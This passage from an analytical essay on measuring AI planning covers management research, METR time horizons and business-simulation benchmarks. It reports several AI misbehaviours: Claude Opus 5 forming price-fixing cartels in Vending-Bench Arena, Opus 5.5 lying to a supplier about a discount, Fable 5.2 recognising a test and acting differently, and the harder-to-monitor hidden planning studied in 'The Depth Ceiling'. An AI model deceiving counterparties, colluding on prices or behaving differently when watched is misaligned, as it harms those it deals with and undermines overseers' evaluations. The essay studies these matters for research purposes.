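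These are still correlations, and successful organizations can more easily spare staff to write plans. Managers who think their organization is well run may also rate both its planning and its performance highly. The studies mostly measured how thoroughly organizations planned, so a careful one-year plan could score higher than a vague ten-year one.

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg has long argued that planning gets too much credit. He distinguishes deliberate strategies, which leaders intend in advance, from emergent ones, patterns that develop as an organization acts and learns. A company might sell one product to a hospital, find that other hospitals want it, and become a medical supplier without anyone deciding that it should. Someone looking back could easily assume that the company had planned this.

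Mintzberg's favourite example is Honda, which began selling motorcycles in the United States in 1959 and had nearly half the market by 1964. The Boston Consulting Group explained this in a 1975 report for the British government, whose own motorcycle industry was collapsing. According to the report, Honda's huge sales of small motorcycles in Japan had brought down its costs. It then used this advantage to sell small, cheap motorcycles to Americans who had never owned one, before moving on to larger models.

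Richard Pascale, another management scholar, later interviewed the Honda executives who had been involved, and in 1984 he published a very different story. They told him they had no real strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something in America. They expected to do best with their larger motorcycles, because Americans liked big ones. But Americans rode further and faster than the Japanese, and the motorcycles began to leak oil and break down. Meanwhile, the executives had been running errands around Los Angeles on Honda's smallest model, the 50cc Super Cub. People noticed, and a buyer from the department store Sears called. The executives had been reluctant to promote the Super Cub in case it hurt their image with serious motorcyclists, but with the larger models breaking down, they had little choice.

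Michael Goold, who worked on the 1975 report, replied that its purpose was to help British manufacturers decide what to do next, not to record how Honda's managers made their decisions. Telling a failing company to experiment and see what happens would not have helped much. Pascale's account also relies on what executives remembered more than twenty years later.

The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Honda discovered by accident that Americans wanted small motorcycles, but it could exploit the discovery because it already made them cheaply and in enormous numbers. Its executives had little lookahead about the American market, but they were persistent and had a strong company behind them. A newcomer without Honda's factories might have noticed the same demand and been unable to meet it. Honda is also a single case that people remember because it ended well. Many companies must have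 entered foreign markets without a plan and failed, and management scholars seldom interview their executives.

Recent experiments provide better evidence about how much to rely on a plan. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues (2020) gave business training to 116 Italian start-ups. They taught a randomly chosen half to treat their business idea as a scientific theory by stating what would have to be true for it to work, testing those assumptions and deciding in advance what result would change their minds. These companies performed better on average and were more likely to switch to a different idea. Camuffo and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 759 firms in four trials. The training again improved performance, and it made founders more likely to abandon an idea altogether.

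The trained founders had to work out what their ideas implied before they could test them, which takes some lookahead and probably a good deal of general intelligence. But they gained by finding out early that a plan was wrong, and measuring how far ahead they planned would not capture that advantage.

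## What the METR time horizon measures

Discussions of how far ahead AI systems can plan often rely on METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. On METR's best-known chart, the horizon rises from a few minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026. Like Jaques's time-span for jobs, it expresses a complicated ability as a length of time, so it is easy to mistake for how far ahead an AI can plan. How well it measures that depends on what the tasks are like and how METR times them.

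### How METR calculates it

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, such as writing a particular function or training a program to sort data into categories. A scoring program checks whether the result is correct.

Typically about four skilled contractors attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to each project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, who would be slower than a colleague already familiar with the code.

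The AI then makes six attempts at every task. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. Reviewers look for attempts in which the AI cheated and correct the scores if necessary.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

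Here p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and about 1.39 when p is 80%. A more capable AI has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and β is 1. It has a 27% chance of completing a task twice that long and a 73% chance of completing one half as long. For an 80% chance, the log-odds have to rise by 1.39, so the task has to be shorter by a factor of 2^1.39, or about 2.6. The 80% horizon is therefore about 122 minutes. If β were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 65 minutes, and the ratio between the two horizons would be closer to the fivefold gap that METR reported in 2025.

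The same curve with β = 1 gives a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Among tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model may always complete some and never complete others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original analysis. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern in the data on 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

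In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR wrote that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps. If agents failed only because of random slips at each step, as the compounding formula assumes, they would often fail a task once and complete it on the next attempt. Repeated failure at the same task suggests that the task contains something the agent can't do. Longer tasks may be harder partly because they are more likely to contain such obstacles.

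### The estimates from 2023 to 2026

METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. However, METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

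The new tasks also changed the trend. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR attributes these changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to chance variation between runs. The models had not changed, so the measured speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

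| AI model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | No reliable estimate |

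The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1. The estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March that looked much too low.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the suite. METR can only locate the point where an AI fails half the time if the suite has plenty of tasks that the AI fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Later models may have much longer horizons, but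 METR can't determine how much longer with this set of tasks.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They concentrated on abilities that could speed up AI research, which the rest of their title describes as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The article gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months, which is close to the 131 days METR estimated in January for models since 2023 and much shorter than its original estimate of seven months.

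The models did less well on work that requires judgement. They were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. They also had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. The models are improving at this task, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A borderline score apparently doesn't mean that METR's staff would want to use the design.

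Part of the explanation is how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer immediately, as it can in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Such decisions are the part of a long project that depends most on planning. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

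METR has also changed how it tests individual models before release. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten working days. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five difficult tasks can reveal a large difference between two models, but they are too few to fit a curve of success against task length.

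METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. METR received no payment for this work, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

### How much depends on the human times

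On METR's chart, an increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian found that the first is much easier to achieve. They refitted METR's data using a flexible curve, instead of METR's straight line, to show how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one.

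A small improvement can therefore move an AI's horizon across most of that range. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely than one with a 4-minute horizon to succeed at tasks of any given length. Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks more accurately than METR's did, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

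The criticism applies mostly to older models. Above 30 minutes the relation is close to a straight line again, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But they warn that the pattern may not hold for longer tasks. If tasks of 50 to 500 hours were about equally hard for AI, a modest improvement could raise the horizon from about a week of work to several months.

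Errors in the human completion times could shift all the time horizons up or down. METR had no valid times for 29% of its tasks, so it used experts' estimates for them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to include this uncertainty and the uncertainty from having only a few attempts per task, which made the confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

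METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. They might have needed much longer to finish, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. On the other hand, METR thinks its contractors took longer than experts would in their usual jobs, because the contractors were unfamiliar with the projects.

The doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time were twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, but the rate of growth would stay the same. However, the reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger contractors, which would make those tasks look too short. That would lower the estimates for the newest models and make progress look slower than it is.

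Another weakness is that the data include few tasks near an AI's limit. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original data. METR had published the topic of each one. A company that trained its models on similar problems could, perhaps by accident, raise their scores without improving their general ability much.

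Task length also predicts difficulty much better in software than in some other fields. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains, but on visual computer tasks the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. On questions about videos, it found little correlation between how long a person takes and whether an AI succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found a weak link between the two across a broad range of economically useful tasks. In such fields, an employer may learn very little from a 50% horizon about which tasks an AI can do.

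### Real work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed assigned research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users.

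How fast that is depends on β. Going from 23% to 46% success raises the log-odds by about 1.05. If β is 1, the agents' horizon roughly doubled in seven months, but if β is 0.6, it doubled every four months, about as fast as on METR's chart.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with projections based on METR's data. METR has no reliable estimates for the newest models, so some forecasters infer their time horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data implied for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which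 puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. This objection is serious because METR has never measured an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours and considers its own figures unreliable above 16 hours. Extending the trend too far could explain much of the gap, in which case the comparison counts more against the forecasters than against METR's measurements.

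Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses the same models on both sides.

The last objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR checks its tasks and removes faulty ones, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed, or leave out information it needs. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on the possible tasks, its 80% horizon would be about 47 minutes instead of 122. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any length. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but they would have to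 be common to explain a factor of 33.

OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate. They may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original suite, as Newsroom America notes. METR similarly found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

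The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

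The sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to explain if AI is improving only on tests that a computer can score. Even so, very capable models still fail at most of these projects. The index is a better measure of the ability to do paid work than of planning, because the client has already decided what to make and can judge the result on delivery.

### Long tasks that need little planning

METR designed its tasks to compare AI with people fairly, which meant leaving out much of what makes long plans difficult. The instructions state the goal, and the agent gets its score soon after it finishes, even if the same task would take a person two days. The agent never has to turn down a small reward now for a larger one later, so the tasks don't test patience. They also don't test the kind of strategy that matters for power, which includes anticipating opponents and winning allies.

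The typical long task METR describes is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The agent has to persist and remember what it has tried, but it can choose each repair by looking at the current fault, without working out what will happen ten repairs later.

Even a months-long task may need little foresight if the goal is clear enough. Cotra's essay mentions AI agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person many weeks or months. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. Programmers have known for decades how to build one, and an agent can test its compiler on thousands of existing programs and fix whatever fails. The agent may still need to plan the overall design, but it can correct many bad decisions as soon as a test exposes them.

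Some short tasks need a lot of foresight, such as the gem puzzles that researchers use to study lookahead. A chief executive might spend four hours deciding whether to sell a product at a loss to drive out a rival. METR's measure would count this as a four-hour task, even if the executive doesn't learn for three years whether the plan worked.

The figure is also a poor way to test whether planning predicts power better than general intelligence does. Nguyen and Fithian scored each AI's ability by which tasks it solved, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons. Forecasters can also estimate a model's horizon from its results on many other benchmarks, though the accuracy of these estimates above 16 hours is unknown. A researcher who used the METR horizon to represent planning and benchmark scores to represent intelligence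 might measure much the same ability twice.

The METR horizon still matters for estimating danger, because an AI that couldn't complete long tasks would struggle to carry out a long plan, however good the plan was. An increase from 5 to 16 hours is good evidence that an AI can do more work without help, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the consequences of that work further into the future.

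## How AI agents do when they run a simulated company for a year

In 2022, Barak and Edelman could only imagine an AI chief executive. Researchers have since put AI agents in charge of simulated companies and measured how much money the agents make over six to sixteen months.

These simulations resemble strategic planning more than long coding tasks do. The agent has to infer some of the most important facts, such as how much customers will pay, from sales. It pays for research or advertising now and learns weeks later whether it spent the money well. In some simulations, competitors improve their products in the meantime. Mistakes also compound, since unhappy customers damage the company's reputation and make new customers harder to win.

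### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, June 2026) covers an especially wide range of decisions. It tests 16 AI models by putting each in charge of a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. Each agent started with $1 million and no customers, and its score was the cash it held after 500 simulated days. It had 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers, and it could write programs that combined them.

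The simulated market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a hidden minimum quality they will accept at a given price. These standards drift, the economy expands and contracts, and competitors raise customers' expectations. Competitors quickly catch up when the agent improves the product for everyone, but improvements for a single group are harder to copy.

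Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Only three models finished any run with more than $1 million, and each also went bankrupt at least once.

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
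| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

Some of these models did worse overall than their best runs suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies failed around day 190, so its average final balance was less than $4 million. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point but never finished a run with more than $33,000.

No model matched a simple program that doesn't use AI. The program keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. It never works out the future consequences of a decision, but its designers did some of that work in advance by trying many settings in the simulator and keeping the most profitable ones. Each AI had to learn about the market while running the company. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that the best possible strategy would make about $2.2 billion, or 140 times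 as much as the program.

To find out which abilities went with success, the study compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three models that always went bankrupt. The two successful models spent more of their advertising money on the channel that worked best for each group of customers. The other three did worse than if they had chosen channels at random. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately and wrote more plans for what to do if something went wrong. The measure of planning was crude, because it only counted how often each model used the word "if".

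Forecasting is the closest of these abilities to lookahead, although four weeks is a short time in a 500-day simulation. The comparison can't show which ability mattered most, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are more capable in general than the three models that failed and would probably have scored higher on almost any measure.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and none of the models they tested made a profit. They conclude that current models struggle to coordinate decisions even when the goal is near. Another possibility is that a company that starts with no customers can't earn back its first investments in 50 days, however well it is managed. Running the rule-based program for 50 days would help settle this.

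### Keeping track of clients and stock

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, April 2026) depends more heavily on memory. It gave each of 12 models a simulated start-up to run for a year, with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent chooses contracts and assigns staff to finish them by a deadline. It can see only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written in a notebook.

About a third of the clients are untrustworthy. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work it requires at least triples, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. These clients offer good fees and nothing identifies them in advance, so the agent has to notice which contracts fail and write down who offered them.

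Suppose an agent completes every honest contract and fails every dishonest one, losing 35% of the advertised fee each time it fails. If it chooses at random from a market where 32% of contracts are dishonest, it earns an average of 0.68 − 0.32 × 0.35, or about 57% of the fee. Avoiding dishonest clients would raise its income per contract by about three-quarters. Yet half of the models accepted dishonest contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random. He et al. attribute 47% of bankruptcies to dishonest clients.

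Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Two other models made smaller profits and seven lost money. The best models concentrated on one or two clients from early on. Each success builds trust with the client, which can eventually halve the work its contracts require.

Notebook use was the strongest predictor of success. Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and by turn 25 had usually listed the clients to avoid. But good notes didn't guarantee success, and some models succeeded with few notes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes almost as often as Opus and lost money, while Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two per run and nearly doubled its starting funds.

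In one run, Sonnet wrote itself a rule to take one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. He and colleagues treat this as a failure to act on sound reasoning, but their instructions told agents to run several contracts at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following those. Grok 4.20 is a clearer example because, with six days of money left, it accepted a contract from a client whose contracts it had always failed.

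*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models by having one agent manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The simulation was based on a vending company's sales records. Products can expire, new stock takes about three days to arrive, and each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that follows standard inventory rules. It estimates demand from the last 30 days, restocks weekly and experiments with prices.

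The program turned 40,000 yuan into 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol did better in all three of its runs, averaging 309,000. The other four models (GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3) averaged between 92,000 and 148,000 and never beat the program, though they always made a profit. So a model can outperform a sensible fixed rule, which no model had done on CEO-Bench a few months earlier. The two simulations are too different to show how much of this is progress.

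Many of the mistakes in AutoVend had little to do with planning far ahead. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek paid for a visit to add four items to a machine. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units than it had, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty about a quarter of the time, even when the warehouse had stock for them.

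### Vending-Bench 2

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent has $500, one vending machine in San Francisco and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It looks for suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and even reliable ones can go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

The most recent scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Neither includes a score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

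| AI model | Average final balance | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 15 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 24 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 24 September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15 November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 24 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 24 September 2026 |

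Models have become more persistent. In the original Vending-Bench, from 2025, every model fell into loops of failure and rarely recovered. Andon Labs now finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout the simulated year. They also get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, although it did about twice as well as GPT-6 Astra on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recognized the test and remembered details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trap. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Fable 5.2 also had trouble with its memory.

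Suspicion of this kind may affect other tests too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In a business simulation, an agent that thinks the world is fake might take more or fewer risks than it would with a real company.

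### Whether low scores mean poor planning

An agent can lose money in these simulations for reasons other than poor planning. In YC-Bench, most models failed many contracts because they assigned too few employees or the wrong ones. They had all the figures needed to calculate whether the staff could finish on time, so this was mainly a failure of arithmetic or attention.

Memory also affects the scores. When He and colleagues let four models see more of their own history, three did best with 30 turns rather than 20, and one of them more than doubled its final balance. Beyond a certain point, though, seeing more turns made all four do worse. The software around a model matters too. On CEO-Bench, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned much less when they worked through Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding tools, because they took fewer actions per simulated day. A model's capacity for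 foresight presumably doesn't change with its software, so the final balance is a poor measure of foresight.

It is also unclear how well a person would do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, nearly four times Gemini 4 Carbon's score. But Andon Labs calculated this figure rather than measuring how people did in the game. Even a skilled shopkeeper might lose a lot of money while learning the simulation's rules.

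The same models rank differently on two of these simulations, which suggests that the simulations don't measure a single planning ability. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Vending-Bench 2, with $10,937 against $9,619. On CEO-Bench, Opus 4.7's best run ended with about $71,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol's best ended with $11.31 million. Chance could explain part of this, since GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs. Even so, a researcher testing whether planning predicts power better than general intelligence could get a different answer depending on which simulation they used.

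### Profit and power

Most of these agents compete against formulas. In CEO-Bench, when an agent improves its product, customers come to expect 20% to 50% of that improvement from every company. The competitor that raises these expectations never starts a price war or tries to drive the agent out of business. Even so, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Chen and colleagues removed this competitor. A competitor that planned its own moves would presumably be harder to beat.

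The scoring also rewards agents for cash rather than a lasting position. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early but had none left by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Losing customers this way can be consistent with a sensible plan to maximize cash on day 500. An agent that wanted lasting influence over a market would have had to keep its customers, and only Fable 5 did so among the three profitable models.

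Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to a contest for power, because several AI agents run vending machines at the same location. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, averaging $10,530. The other two averaged about $8,000. All three made less than they had when playing alone. GPT-6 Sol had also done best of the three alone, but four games are too few to show that solo profits reliably predict success against rivals.

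Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its arena games. Joining a cartel takes some patience, since each member gives up the quick profit from undercutting the others. Opus 5.5, a newer model, considered about thirty such agreements and rejected them all, so a model may avoid a profitable long-term strategy for reasons unrelated to its ability to plan.

Other tactics need almost no foresight. Opus 5.5 asked a supplier for a discount, didn't get one, then told a second supplier that it was already paying the discounted price. The second supplier matched it. A real wholesaler might have asked to see an invoice. Chen and colleagues warn that the AI-simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench can reward promises that no real business would believe, so they designed CEO-Bench to rely mostly on fixed rules.

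In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think of their own business ideas and try to make money from real customers. On 5 December 2026, it listed 15 businesses, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales, and every one was losing money, with losses from $18 to $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures don't show that the agents will fail. They do show a difficulty that the simulations mostly leave out. Real people can ignore a new business completely, whereas advertising in CEO-Bench brings in customers according to a formula.

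## How planning could be tested apart from knowledge and reliability

A simulated company's final balance depends on much more than planning, so a better test would hold the agent's knowledge and its reliability at each step fixed and vary only how much foresight the task requires. Lookahead, persistence and patience each need their own test. When evaluators test the effect of task length, they have to separate how well the agent chooses a plan from how well it carries it out.

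### Lookahead

The simplest test of lookahead is a set of puzzles that differ only in how many steps ahead the agent must think. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released an early collection for language models, PlanBench, in 2023. In its best-known problems, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about a third of these. By late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 98%, so the standard problems are no longer much use for ranking today's models. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words, o1-preview solved only 53%, although the logic was the same. A high score can therefore partly reflect familiarity with the problems rather than planning ability.

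A single planning score can also hide a specific weakness. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 1,040 questions of eight types. Two separate abilities explained the results better than one did. The first is working out which actions are possible now and what each would change. The second is judging whether a goal can be reached and which conditions every successful plan must meet along the way. Increasing model size and having models write out their reasoning improved the first ability but barely affected the second, which is closer to seeing where a course of action leads. The largest models tested had only 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the best systems.

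Researchers can also estimate lookahead from how an agent plays a game. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to study people. This game is probably less common than chess in the models' training data, so they can rely less on memory. The study ran a tournament of 27 models, and full written reasoning was available for 14 of them. The researchers used GPT-5 to extract every sequence of moves considered in that reasoning. The 14 models looked 1 to 3.5 plies ahead on average, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. Models that considered more first moves won more often. After the researchers adjusted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often a model won.

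The models also made little use of the lookahead they wrote down. For every model analysed, a formula that used only the position right after each possible move predicted the model's choices better than one that used the whole sequence of moves. In three models, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision 32% to 60% of the time. When they restored only the discussion of the move's immediate result, the decision changed less than 5% of the time, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

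These results come from one game and don't cover the strongest proprietary models. The human figures are estimated from people's moves, not from records of their thoughts. Jiang and colleagues' work on planning horizons suggests that ignoring deep analysis may be sensible if a model's predictions several moves ahead are unreliable. Researchers could check this by giving the model correct evaluations of distant positions. A model that still ignored them would have a problem with planning, while one that used them would have been held back by its poor predictions.

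### Planning without written reasoning

An agent might also plan without writing anything down, which would make its plans much harder to monitor. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested this with star-shaped graphs, in which several equally long paths lead out from the centre. The model has to name the first point on the path that ends at a given target. The paths look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the whole path internally before it answers.

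GPT-5.4 solved paths of up to seven steps with its written reasoning turned off. GPT-4o learned to solve five-step paths after training on the task. Models trained on five steps could then solve up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. Models allowed to write out their reasoning solved paths of twenty steps, the longest tried. A model passed at a given length if it did detectably better than chance, so these figures are upper limits on the lengths models could solve reliably.

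The main confound is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes its next word. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, which needs no planning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps in one turn without written reasoning. If a model can plan only a few steps ahead without writing them down, the cause may therefore be a general limit on unwritten computation. The limit also depends on training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks handled at least 15 steps after training on a mix of easy and hard problems.

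Models do some hidden planning in ordinary writing. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen found that some models represented the word "accountant" internally before writing it, which made them write "an" instead of "a" before it. This ability increased with model size, but even the larger models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

### Persistence

To test persistence, an evaluator could start an agent on a long project and then disrupt the work, for example by restarting the agent with nothing but its notes or by removing a supplier that its plan depended on. A persistent agent changes a plan that no longer works but keeps the goal, so the evaluator should score changes to the plan separately from changes to the goal. Neither repeating the failed plan nor taking up a different goal should count as persistence.

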